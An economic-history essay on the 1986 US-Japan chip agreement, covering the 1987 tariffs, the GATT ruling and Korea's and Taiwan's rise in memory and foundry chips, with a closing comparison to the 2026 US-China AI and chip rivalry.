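Japanese officials denied any dumping in third countries. In March the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lured sales agents of the Japanese chipmaker Oki Electric into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong for less than the American floor price, and US trade officials showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators. Irwin tells this story briefly in a footnote. The invoices disproved the denial, but they could not show how common such sales were, because the buyer had set out to find one. The American floor price also did not apply in Hong Kong.

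### The tariffs

On 19 March the Senate voted 93 to 0 to urge the administration to force Japan to comply. Eight days later the White House announced tariffs of 100 percent on Japanese goods worth $300 million a year, after the Commerce Department had suggested $1 billion. The tariffs took effect on 17 April, less than two weeks before Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone was due to visit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Imposes 100% Tariffs on Japan Goods* (1987).

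The administration taxed finished goods instead of chips, because American computer makers needed the chips. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tariffs imposed* lists desktop and laptop computers with processors of 16 bits or more, colour televisions with 18- to 20-inch screens, and power tools such as drills and sanders. NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita made many of these goods, and American shoppers could easily buy other brands of everything except laptops. The choice also met the chip industry's conditions. According to GAO's *International Trade* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, the industry supported sanctions if they fell on the companies that were selling below cost and did not hurt American users.

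The administration attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in the Japanese market. The second charge was weaker because Japan had promised "gradual and steady" improvement over five years, and the administration was judging it on two quarters of data. The foreign share rose to 9.0 percent in the first quarter of 1987, but that figure came out only after officials had begun preparing the tariffs.

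In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), Ronald Reagan blamed Japan's "inability to enforce" the agreement. In the legal finding he signed the same day, he used harsher language, calling Japan's conduct "unjustifiable and unreasonable". "Inability" was closer to the truth, at least on prices, which makes it unclear why punishing Japan would help.

The tariffs had critics in Washington as well as Tokyo. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War* compared a trade war to "mutual assured destruction" and urged the US government to lift the tariffs in exchange for lower Japanese barriers to American beef, citrus fruit, telecommunications equipment and construction firms. Japan argued that the tariffs broke GATT rules and held formal consultations about them in August, but the United States kept the tariffs in place.

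### Why the tariffs changed prices

Reagan removed some of the tariffs in two steps. In June, shortly before a summit of the main industrial countries, he lifted those on $51 million of goods because Japan had partly complied on dumping. On 4 November he suspended those on another $84 million, saying that dumping in third countries had stopped. The tariffs on the remaining $165 million, imposed over market access, stayed in place until the 1991 agreement.

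Contract prices in Europe moved much as the administration wanted. Dataquest, a market research firm, collected these prices, and the United States gave them to the GATT panel.

| Date | 256K DRAM in Europe | 256K EPROM in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 1986 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| 8 December 1986 | $1.75 | $3.75 |
| 6 April 1987 | $1.90 | $3.75 |
| 18 May 1987 | $2.15 | $5.00 |
| 29 June 1987 | $2.50 | $5.10 |
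| 5 October 1987 | $2.75 | $5.10 |

The DRAM price fell by 30 percent in the first three months after the signing, while MITI was supposed to be monitoring. The EPROM price rose by a third in the first half of May, a few weeks after the tariffs took effect. Demand alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since the computer boom affected EPROMs much less than DRAMs. The rise may have been more gradual than it looks, because the listed EPROM price hadn't changed since October and Dataquest may not have updated it often. Japan's figures, in yen, show no clear rise in export prices to Europe before August. The panel said the data as a whole "did not present a clear picture", though there was some evidence of higher prices.

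The tariffs put pressure on Japanese companies in two ways. They hit the same corporate groups that made the chips, so if one division sold DRAMs cheaply in Singapore, a sister division could now lose its American computer sales. They also hit every group on the list, regardless of which company had been undercutting the others, so the more cautious companies had a reason to want the rest made to comply.

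The April 1987 tariffs also made MITI's warnings believable. A company that ignored the ministry had previously risked a slow licence, but now it risked another round of American tariffs or a Japanese law forcing it to comply. Irwin writes that the tariffs "played directly into MITI's hands" and that some officials there were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs showed that companies should do as MITI told them. The United States now depended on the Japanese government's influence over its chip industry, which it had complained about for years.

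MITI's output cuts, which began in February before the tariffs, and strong demand for DRAMs by the end of the year also raised prices in 1987. DRAM prices would probably have recovered without the tariffs, but later. The sanctions deserve more credit for raising EPROM prices and for getting companies to take the output cuts seriously.

### Europe's complaint

The European Community had complained to GATT within weeks of the signing. It thought the agreement had raised chip prices for American computer makers and was now raising them for everyone else so that the Americans would not be at a disadvantage. GATT's governing council agreed to set up a panel on 15 April, two days before the American tariffs began (Raghavan, 1987, *GATT Panel to Look Into U.S.-Japan Chips Agreement*). Japan was the only defendant, though the United States took part in the hearings.

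Two GATT rules mattered most. Article VI lets a country put duties on dumped imports if they injure its own industry. Article XI forbids governments to restrict imports or exports by any means other than duties and taxes. The Europeans argued that only the importing country could decide whether dumping did it more harm than good, and that it might well prefer cheap chips. The Americans replied that they needed price checks in third countries to stop cheap chips from entering the United States through those countries. The Europeans answered that this reasoning would let any government control its exports of any product to any country.

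Japan called its monitoring "mere watching". It argued that companies had chosen to raise their prices, and that Japanese society was "not so feudalistic" that they would simply obey a request. The United States denied that GATT protected any right to dump. It also accused the Europeans of contradicting themselves by complaining about artificially high chip prices while investigating Japanese companies for selling chips in Europe at up to 30 percent below cost. But both complaints could be valid, because a price can rise from $1.90 to $2.50 under government pressure and still be below an official estimate of cost.

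### The ruling

The panel reported in March 1988. It first had to decide whether requests with no legal force could count as a restriction. Article XI refers to "measures", while other GATT rules refer to laws and regulations, so the panel concluded that legal status did not settle the matter. It could also draw on a recent dispute over farm imports, in which Japan had argued the opposite of its current position, defending its informal controls on farmers on the grounds that "it was irrelevant whether or not the measures were mandatory and statutory".

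The panel then held that a non-binding request counts as a restriction if companies have strong enough reasons to comply and the result depends on the government's involvement. On the first condition, it found that by April 1987 every Japanese exporter must have known that the government had given the United States an undertaking, that breaking it would hurt Japan, and that MITI had the figures to identify whoever was responsible.

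On the second part, the panel looked at what companies did when MITI pressed them less. From September 1986 to January 1987, they produced and sold as before. They changed only after MITI cut the licence threshold, repeated its requests and revised its production forecasts. Japan's position paper described "recently-ordered production cut-backs" and put output in the second quarter of 1987 at 32 percent below late 1986. Japan had also told the panel that if companies ignored MITI, "the whole dumping prevention mechanism would collapse".

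The GATT panel ruled that the requests, the compulsory price reports, the monitoring and the forecasts together formed a system of export control that broke Article XI. Licence delays of up to three months were a separate breach, since an earlier GATT case had treated a licence as automatic if it was issued within five working days. Japan had already fixed the delays in November 1987 by separating the price checks from the licences.

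Article VI did not excuse Japan's measures, because it does not address what exporting countries may do about dumping. For the same reason, the panel did not accept the European claim that only importing countries may act against it. Because the panel had already found a breach of Article XI, it saw no need to decide whether the price monitoring also broke the rules on equal treatment, commercial freedom and publication.

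The Europeans lost on market access. They had argued that Japan favoured American chips, but the panel found no sign of this in MITI's instructions to chip buyers. Sales of other foreign chips in Japan had grown faster than sales of American chips, although from a tiny base. The panel also noted that the United States was keeping its market-access tariffs because American sales had not risen as expected, which did not suggest special treatment.

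The United States told the panel that the industry's expectations of a market share "certainly were not a commitment by governments", yet it was imposing tariffs on $165 million of Japanese goods because that share had not grown.

### Between Washington and Brussels

The United States had punished Japan for controlling its exporters too little, and a GATT panel had now ruled that its controls went too far. A MITI official said it was "almost impossible" to find a solution that would satisfy both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*. Michael Smith, the deputy US Trade Representative, read the ruling differently. He stressed that the panel had objected to Japan's measures "in their totality", which suggested that some of them might survive.

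When GATT's members adopted the report in May 1988, Japan's ambassador, Yoshio Hatano, said he understood it to allow exporting countries to act against dumping. SUNS (1988), a news bulletin on trade diplomacy in Geneva, reported that others disputed this reading. Hatano still promised to bring the monitoring into line with the rules, but the USITC (1988) noted in June that the changes were incomplete.

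Japan's changes to its export monitoring took until March 1989, when Hatano told the GATT Council that Japan would collect export prices only after the chips had left the country (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). MITI could no longer hold up a shipment over its price, but it still collected the figures, so the change was narrower than Irwin suggests when he writes that Japan gave up monitoring sales in third countries. MITI also dissolved the committee that had drawn up its production forecasts.

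The European Community then reached its own agreement with Japan in 1989, which set minimum export prices for chips sold in Europe. This was consistent with its argument in Geneva, where it had objected to other governments deciding what Europeans should pay, but not to price floors as such. European computer makers still faced a price floor, though it was lower than what American buyers were paying for the same chips in early 1991.

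### What the monitoring achieved, and what it cost

Monitoring worked best where the Americans had the companies' own figures and could punish a company directly. The price floors held in the United States within months, although companies could also divert chips most easily from that market. MITI had the fullest information about third-country markets but the least reason to share it. American price comparisons and a CIA operation, rather than MITI's files, produced the evidence that embarrassed Japan. MITI's reports were useful mainly as a threat, because each company knew that the ministry could see its prices.

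MITI's controls also hurt buyers in countries outside the agreement. Hong Kong told the panel that the price of a 256K DRAM had risen by 20 to 50 percent in the year to July 1987. Singapore reported an increase from $1.80 to $2.70, and Brazil reported a rise of 10 to 25 percent. These governments were arguing a case, and prices were recovering from a slump, so MITI was not responsible for the whole increase. Delivery delays are easier to attribute to the licensing system. In Singapore, the wait for Japanese chips had been four to six weeks and grew to as much as three months. Small assemblers without long-term contracts or the money to hold large stocks were hit hardest. Hong Kong's manufacturers had to switch to other suppliers, often at higher cost. None of these countries had a say in the agreement, although it included a statement that nothing in it was intended to undermine the interests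 of third countries.

The monitoring may also have made it easier for the big Japanese producers to cut output instead of prices in 1989. Japan told the panel that the monitoring "helped to stamp out suspicion among companies" that others were cheating. Japan meant this as a defence, but the same assurance would also hold a cartel together.

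## How Korean and Taiwanese firms rose while Japan declined

The price floors and export checks bound only Japanese companies, so chipmakers elsewhere could sell at the higher prices without the restrictions. Korean firms took advantage of this. Their share of world DRAM sales rose from 3 percent in 1987 to almost 19 percent in 1991, while Japanese firms' share fell from nearly 80 percent to 57 percent, according to Dataquest figures in the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*.

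Irwin writes that higher DRAM prices "accelerated the entry" of three Korean companies, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Japan's output cuts helped to raise prices everywhere. Korean firms had no price floors and no ministry asking them to make less, so they could sell all their chips at the high prices and spend the profits on plants for the next generation. The floors also made it harder for Japanese firms to drive the newcomers out by undercutting them. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) mentions allegations that Japanese firms had tried to do this when the first Korean 64K chips came out in the mid-1980s.

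All of this is plausible, but it can explain only part of the shift. Samsung and Hyundai entered the chip business three years before the two governments signed the agreement, and Japanese firms earned far more from the high prices than Korean firms did.

### Korean firms before the agreement

Korea had assembled chips for foreign companies since the mid-1960s but hardly made any. *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (Kim, 1996) puts wafer processing, the making of the chips themselves, at 4.3 percent of the country's semiconductor business in 1983. That February, Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. Samsung made consumer electronics and often had trouble getting chips from Japan, where its suppliers were also its competitors.

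The Korean government was sceptical. Shin writes that the Korea Development Institute, a state research body, advised in a confidential report that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, income per head above $10,000 and a home market for more than half its output. Korea had about 40 million people and exported nearly all the chips it made. A senior official said privately that the chip venture would be Lee's first business failure.

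Samsung licensed its first DRAM technology from Micron, the American firm that later accused it of dumping. It also set up a Silicon Valley subsidiary to develop products, which the parent company mass-produced in Korea. The table compares Samsung's progress with the year each DRAM generation first appeared.

| Generation | First appeared | Samsung's progress | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1979 | Developed in November 1983, exported from autumn 1984 | Micron licence |
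| 256K | 1982 | Developed at the end of 1984 | Micron's help |
| 1M | 1985 | Developed in 1985, mass production from 1987 | Its own |
| 4M | 1989 | Mass production by the end of 1989 | Its own, with a state research programme |
| 16M | 1991 | First company to mass-produce it, in 1991 | Its own, with a state research programme |

Samsung had closed most of the gap before DRAM prices soared in 1988. It had its own 1-megabit DRAM design before the agreement was signed, so the agreement can't have given Samsung the ability to make modern chips, though it may have funded some of the later steps.

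Hyundai, which made cars and ships, had a harder time. It started with static memory chips to avoid competing with the Japanese in DRAMs, but too many were defective. In 1985 it switched to DRAMs, using designs from Vitelic, a small American company, and fewer than 30 percent of the resulting 256K chips worked. It learned to make 256K chips properly by producing them under contract for Texas Instruments between 1986 and 1991. Goldstar, now LG, stayed out of DRAMs until 1989 and made mostly logic chips, largely for its own products.

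Samsung's first chip exports reached the United States just as prices collapsed. By the end of 1986 it had lost about 200 billion won on chips, or roughly $250 million. In 1984 and 1985 it invested about three times what it earned from selling chips, using money from its telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses. Hyundai's founder, Chung Ju-yung, had allowed for up to five years of losses.

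### From losses to profits

Prices of 256K chips rose sharply from the end of 1987. Kim cites an estimate that Samsung then earned back in one year what it had invested in the previous five. Hyundai made its first profit on chips in 1988. Goldstar saw how well Samsung had done and started making DRAMs the following year with technology from Hitachi.

Samsung's share of the world memory market rose from 1.4 percent in 1986 to 5.6 percent in 1988 and 10.2 percent in 1993. According to Bown, the Korean share of US chip imports rose from about 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, although a change in customs categories between those years makes the size of the increase uncertain.

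American companies wanted another supplier. In 1988 about 70 percent of Korean semiconductor exports were chips made to order for foreign companies to sell or use as their own, and IBM, Texas Instruments and Intel all bought chips this way. When the engineer Chin Dae-je left IBM in 1987 to join Samsung, IBM gave him a two-month bonus. He told the Los Angeles Times that IBM wanted a strong competitor to break Japan's monopoly in memory.

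### What else helped the Koreans

The timing of these profits fits both the claim about the agreement and the boom in personal computers, which probably raised prices in 1988 more than the output cuts did. The Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success* credits the boom for Samsung's first profits on chips in 1987 and does not mention the agreement. Much of the new demand was for 64K and 256K chips, which Korean firms already knew how to make, while Japanese firms were moving on to the 1M generation.

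The yen also rose sharply. A dollar bought about 240 yen in the summer of 1985 and little more than 120 at the end of 1987. A chip that cost 480 yen to make therefore cost $2.00 at the old rate and almost $4.00 at the new one. The Korean won rose much less. But the stronger yen also raised some costs for Korean chipmakers, because they depended on imported machinery. About half of their imported equipment came from Japan in 1994, the year for which Kim gives a figure.

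The effects of the yen and the agreement are hard to separate. The Commerce Department calculated the price floors from each company's costs, most of which were in yen, so when the yen rose, the floors rose in dollars. A Japanese firm might otherwise have accepted a lower profit to keep its American customers, but it couldn't once the floors were high enough to matter, as they were for 256K chips in 1990.

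The Korean government deserves some credit, though less than official accounts suggest. The Korean Cultural Center (2026) describes the joint development of the 4M DRAM, which began in 1986, as the starting point of the "Korean semiconductor miracle". The government paid about $50 million towards the project, and Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai paid about $47 million. Kim found that the companies never really worked together, because Samsung had already started on its own 4M chip and would not share what it knew. But engineers from rival companies sat on the committees that judged each firm's progress, and this taught Goldstar and Hyundai a good deal about Samsung's work.

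The whole research programme had a budget of $360 million from 1986 to 1993, a little over half of it public money. Samsung alone invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAMs between 1988 and 1991, by Shin's estimate. The government had helped more in the 1970s, when it lent to the largest business groups, known as *chaebol*, at interest rates below inflation to build up heavy industry. The chaebol could then afford to enter the chip business and survive the first losses.

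Family control made such decisions easier. Each group had a central office that could move money and its best engineers from one business to another, and the founder could keep an unprofitable venture going for years. Big Japanese electronics companies also had other businesses to fund their chipmaking, and this had helped them overtake the American merchant firms in memory in the early 1980s. Conglomerate finance therefore explains how the Korean firms survived the slump but not how they overtook the Japanese.

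### Why Japanese firms lost their lead

Money from high DRAM prices did not determine which firms came to lead the market. Japanese firms made an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion in windfall profits after the agreement stopped 256K DRAM prices from falling. They had more cash and experience and better technology than Samsung, yet Samsung became the largest DRAM producer in 1992 and the largest memory producer in 1993.

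Samsung's capital spending averaged 39.8 percent of its chip sales between 1987 and 1992, against 20.5 percent for the industry. From 1988 to 1991 it invested 2.3 times as much in DRAMs each year as Toshiba, the heaviest investor in Japan. Many Japanese firms thought DRAMs were becoming a commodity with thin profits, so they invested in custom chips instead. Korean firms had no comparable alternative, since they lacked the design skills for custom chips and had already invested heavily in memory.

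Samsung also gambled on larger wafers. Until then, only IBM had used 8-inch wafers for volume production, and most firms were still using 6-inch ones. An 8-inch plant cost about 1.4 times as much and produced 1.8 times as many chips, because each wafer had more area. Equipment makers were short of orders in a recession and gave Samsung discounts that cut the cost to 1.2 times that of a 6-inch plant. By these figures, which come from Samsung, a dollar invested in an 8-inch plant produced about 50 percent more chips than a dollar invested in a 6-inch one.

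A second gamble was over chip design. DRAMs store data in tiny capacitors, and by the late 1980s these no longer fitted side by side on the surface. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, put the capacitors in trenches dug into the silicon. Samsung and Hitachi stacked them above the surface. The trench design produced too many defective chips, so Toshiba and NEC had to change course, which delayed their 4M chips. Hitachi briefly took the lead before Samsung overtook it.

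Toshiba still had a working sample of the 16M chip slightly before Samsung, in 1989, and its sample was much faster. But Samsung was the first to mass-produce the chip. Shin attributes this to Samsung having design and manufacturing on the same site and involving production engineers from the beginning. Much of his evidence comes from Samsung's own staff and records, so it is likely to be biased in the company's favour, but the market shares support his conclusion that Samsung was better at getting new chips into volume production.

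The same habit of investing early lasted well beyond the agreement. Samsung increased its spending in 1998 while its competitors were cutting theirs, and it was the first to buy large quantities of equipment for 12-inch wafers. Martin's *How Samsung Got Into the Chip Business* quotes a Samsung veteran who said the company already had new production running when a downturn came, so it could break even while others lost money.

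Korea overtook Japan as the largest memory-producing country in 1999. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses into a new company, Elpida, which took over Mitsubishi's memory business in 2003. Micron eventually bought Elpida. In 2020 none of the world's ten largest chip companies was Japanese, although Bown notes that Japanese firms had dominated the list in 1990.

### What the agreement added

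Any estimate of Samsung's share of the agreement's windfall is rough. In 1988 Samsung held 5.6 percent of the memory market, about a fourteenth of the Japanese share of DRAM sales in 1987. If it earned the same windfall per chip as the Japanese firms, it made between $210 million and $280 million, close to the $250 million it had lost by the end of 1986. This would have paid for six to nine months of its DRAM investment at the rate of the following years. The estimate is on the high side because the computer boom produced part of the windfall and Samsung's costs were probably higher than those of its Japanese rivals. However, Samsung's market share was growing, which would raise the figure.

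Samsung would probably have stayed in the chip business without this money. The group's total losses on chips came to little more than 1 percent of its 1987 sales of $21.1 billion, which were about as large as Toshiba's. Samsung also kept building plants and developing chips through the worst of the slump, when nobody knew that prices would recover. Kim cites one Korean scholar who thought that Samsung's position had become very risky before the boom rescued it. The agreement probably brought Samsung's profits forward and allowed it to invest faster.

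Hyundai was more vulnerable because its designs were poor and in 1987 its sales covered only half of what it had invested. The work for Texas Instruments and the high price of 256K chips came when it badly needed both. Goldstar is the clearest case of entry that the agreement might have caused, since it moved into DRAMs only after seeing Samsung's profits. The computer boom would have produced some of those profits anyway, so even here the agreement was only one of several causes.

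American, European and Taiwanese companies could also sell at the high prices of 1988, but only Korean firms used the shortage to take a large share of the market. They were already making the scarce chips, and they belonged to business groups that kept investing after prices fell.

Restraint among Japanese producers may have helped Korean firms more than the price floors did. In 1989 the big Japanese firms cut output to keep prices steady. Korean firms had no reason to do the same, and buyers who couldn't get enough chips from Japan could turn to them. If the agreement had taught Japanese firms to hold back, as the evidence on their behaviour suggests, it left them exposed to rivals that had not learned to do so. The timing of Korea's gains supports this explanation, but nobody has measured how many customers changed suppliers for this reason.

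### Micron's case against Korea

In April 1992 Micron accused Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai of dumping DRAMs of 1M and above in the United States. The Commerce Department relied on information from Micron for its preliminary dumping margins, published that October, and used the Korean companies' own cost data for the final margins.

| Company | Preliminary margin (percent) | Final margin (percent) |
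|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 87.40 | 0.74 |
| Goldstar | 52.41 | 4.97 |
| Hyundai | 5.99 | 7.19 |

Between the two decisions, Korea offered a deal modelled on the agreement with Japan. It promised to increase purchases of American chips, and its companies would monitor the prices of their exports to the United States. The government would cut or abolish its chip tariff and give American chip designs better legal protection. Micron opposed the deal because it expected high duties, and Washington did not pursue it. Irwin complains that the Commerce Department acted for one company and passed up a tariff cut that would have helped all American chipmakers.

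Samsung's preliminary dumping margin fell by more than 99 percent once officials had its real costs, which casts doubt on other preliminary margins too. The preliminary margins in the case over Japanese 256K chips put great pressure on Japan in 1986, but the case was suspended, and nobody knows how many of them would have held up in a full investigation.

In May 1993 the U.S. International Trade Commission split three to three on whether imports of Korean chips had injured American producers, and the duties survived because US law treats a tie as a finding of injury. The commission's *DRAMs of One Megabit and Above From the Republic of Korea* (1993) lists among the dissenters Anne Brunsdale, who had also dissented in the 64K case against Japan seven years before. An appeal went to the US Court of International Trade, which returned the case to the commission. The commission's *DRAMs of One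 Megabit and Above From the Republic of Korea* (1996) gives its second set of views. Korea also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1997. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors ("DRAMs") of One Megabit and Above* (2000) revoked the duties.

American chip buyers were probably better off without the deal. Japanese and Korean firms together had about three-quarters of the DRAM market in 1991, so a promise by the Koreans to watch their prices might have discouraged competition from the only group of suppliers that was expanding. Low duties did little to stop Korean chips, which made up 16 to 18 percent of US chip imports between 1995 and 2000. In Europe, by contrast, Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar agreed to raise their prices after a dumping investigation, and the arrangement lasted until 1997.

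Korean firms were later accused of charging both too little and too much, as Japanese firms had been in 1982. From 2002 the United States, Europe and Japan put duties on Korean DRAMs to offset government support for Hynix, which Hyundai and LG had formed from their chip businesses. Hynix had received bailouts from its creditor banks, which the Korean state had taken over in the 1997 financial crisis. At about the same time, the US Justice Department was investigating DRAM makers for fixing high prices between 1999 and 2002. Samsung, Hynix and the German firm Infineon pleaded guilty.

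### Taiwan

Bown says that firms in Taiwan, like those in Korea, benefited when Japan limited its exports. But the most important Taiwanese firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), owes little to the price floors. In 1987, Taiwan's government put up $100 million to develop it, with the Dutch electronics company Philips as a partner. Morris Chang, who had spent much of his career as an executive at Texas Instruments, promoted the idea of a "foundry", a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.

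TSMC solved a problem for small design firms, which could pay for the research behind a new chip but not for a plant to make it. It spread the cost of the plant across many customers and did not compete with them by selling its own chips. It had no DRAMs to sell at the high prices of 1988, and expensive memory may even have hurt some of its customers by raising the cost of the computers that used their chips.

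The agreement may have helped Taiwanese foundries indirectly, through changes in American industry. As US companies turned from memory to chips whose value lay in their design, foundries gained potential customers. Shin points out that Qualcomm and other American designers later kept their lead in custom chips by leaving manufacturing to foundries, mainly Taiwanese ones. But most American firms had left DRAMs by the end of 1985, before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain much of the shift.

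The Taiwanese state played a much larger part at the start than the Korean state had, so Taiwan did not have to wait for a conglomerate willing to bear the losses. Its Industrial Technology Research Institute had already spun off a chipmaker, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), in 1980. In Korea, private groups had to build most of the research and manufacturing themselves because the state's electronics institute was too weak to help much with advanced memory.

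Taiwanese memory makers arrived later, after the agreement's price floors had ended. Taiwan's chip exports to the United States grew almost fivefold between 1989 and 1997, when they reached 9 percent of US chip imports. Micron responded with a case against static memory chips from Taiwan and Korea. The U.S. International Trade Commission (1998) approved duties on the Taiwanese chips but not the Korean ones. The duties exceeded 90 percent and lasted until 2002.

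Micron then filed an antidumping petition against Taiwanese DRAMs in October 1998. The Commerce Department again found dumping, but the U.S. International Trade Commission decided in *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors of One Megabit and Above From Taiwan* (1999) that the imports had not injured American producers and did not threaten to. One commissioner dissented and two took no part. Taiwanese DRAM makers therefore faced no duties, unlike the Koreans in 1993, and kept full access to the American market.

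### The chips that AI runs on

AI data centres now depend on chips made by these firms. TSMC makes the processors that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sells for training and running AI models. Those processors need large amounts of fast memory close by, supplied as stacks of DRAM chips by SK Hynix (formerly Hynix), Samsung and Micron. In the second quarter of 2022 Samsung had 43.5 percent of the DRAM market and SK Hynix 27.4 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. American companies still design many of the most valuable chips, but by 2020 the United States had less than 15 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity.

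The memory shortage of 2026 has made this dependence expensive. In a forecast reported by Android Authority in December 2026, the market researcher IDC said that supply agreements and locked-in orders for AI were taking about half of the available memory capacity. In 1988, small computer makers without long-term contracts had the most trouble getting chips. Makers of cheap phones are among those hurt now, and IDC expects them to sell about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

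## How the AI rivalry resembles the 1980s chip dispute and how it differs

The United States and China are disputing who may have AI chips, which companies in Taiwan and Korea now make. The 1986 agreement can teach more about chips than about the AI models that run on them, because the current rivalry resembles the 1980s dispute much more closely in chips.

### The rivalry in December 2026

The leading AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

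Chinese labs lead in open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run because their developers publish the trained parameters. On 3 December 2026 the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

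Government testers have found longer gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched one that OpenAI had released the previous December. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covered only hacking skills and found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

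In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. That now looks like an underestimate, because by Raschka's count the Moonshot model was 95 days behind when its weights came out. By late November, the worry in Beijing was that the gap would widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could grow to nine months because of American export controls (rules that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them) and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a better model's outputs. All these figures compare released models, and labs may have stronger unreleased ones.

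The United States wants to stay ahead in AI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says it aims to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". China wants to be the world's AI leader by 2030, according to Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. China's president, Xi Jinping, has also called for "openness" in AI development, which suits a country whose labs give their models away. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

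### What the two disputes share

Fred Warshofsky's 1989 book *Chip War* is about Japan, while Chris Miller's 2022 book of the same name is about China. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* begins with a librarian's shelf holding the wrong book, and finds some overlap between the worlds the two books describe.

In both disputes, people in Washington believed that far more was at stake than the sales of one product. American chipmakers thought DRAMs were a "technology driver" and were mostly wrong. Today many American policymakers believe that the first country to build AI as capable as people will gain a lasting advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls this belief speculative and very dangerous, because it gives each side a reason to attack before the other gets there. The DRAM case is a reason to ask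 for evidence of such an advantage, though it doesn't settle whether AI is different.

Scale matters in both industries. A lab pays for research and training before it has anything to sell, and serving one more customer then costs relatively little. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to the summary of Stanford University's AI Index in Caixin Global (2026), and few companies can raise money on that scale. Outside money also funds companies that are trying to catch up, as bank loans and chaebol profits did in memory chips. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but its market value in July 2026 was $65 billion.

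Know-how spreads between rivals faster in AI than it did in chipmaking. A memory maker learned mostly from its own defective wafers, although Irwin and Klenow found that some of this learning spread to firms in other countries. An AI lab can study its rivals' published models, copy their methods and train on their outputs. Chow describes Chinese strategy as "fast following". The learning curve therefore protects a leading lab less than it protected a leading DRAM maker, unless AI itself speeds up the leader's research.

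Each country also depends on foreign suppliers, as American computer makers depended on Japanese memory in 1988. Chinese labs still need American-designed chips. Bresnick reports that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Bown notes that when China retaliated against American tariffs in 2018, it left integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment off its list. The United States needs Dutch machines, Japanese materials, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories, as well as Chinese rare earths.

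Industry lobbies are as active as they were in 1986, but they now oppose trade action instead of pushing for it. The SIA started the dispute with Japan, whereas American chipmakers opposed both the tariffs and the export controls that Washington introduced against China from 2018. Bown's explanation is that American firms had little to lose in Japan in the mid-1980s, but by 2020 more than a third of the US industry's revenue came from companies in China.

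The loudest calls for tight controls now come from customers of the chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes two camps. Anthropic and many China hawks want to cut off Chinese access to compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Each company's position suits its business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia would like to sell to them. In July, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, made a similar point about American lab chiefs who were lobbying against open-weight models, telling Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that they would hardly bother unless they saw a serious competitor. The SIA and Micron faced the same suspicion of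 self-interest, but a company's interest does not prove its argument wrong in either case.

### China can retaliate

Japan relied on the United States for its defence and sold much of its output there. When the United States imposed tariffs in 1987, Tokyo complained to GATT but did not retaliate. China, by contrast, is a military rival, and it refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for motors, electronics and weapons.

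China restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025, in retaliation for new American tariffs. On 9 October it announced much wider controls that applied worldwide. Three weeks later Xi met President Donald Trump in South Korea, and China agreed to suspend the October controls. China also promised general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Thompson Hine (2025), a law firm. Lowenkron (2025) reported that China would also end its investigations of American chip companies.

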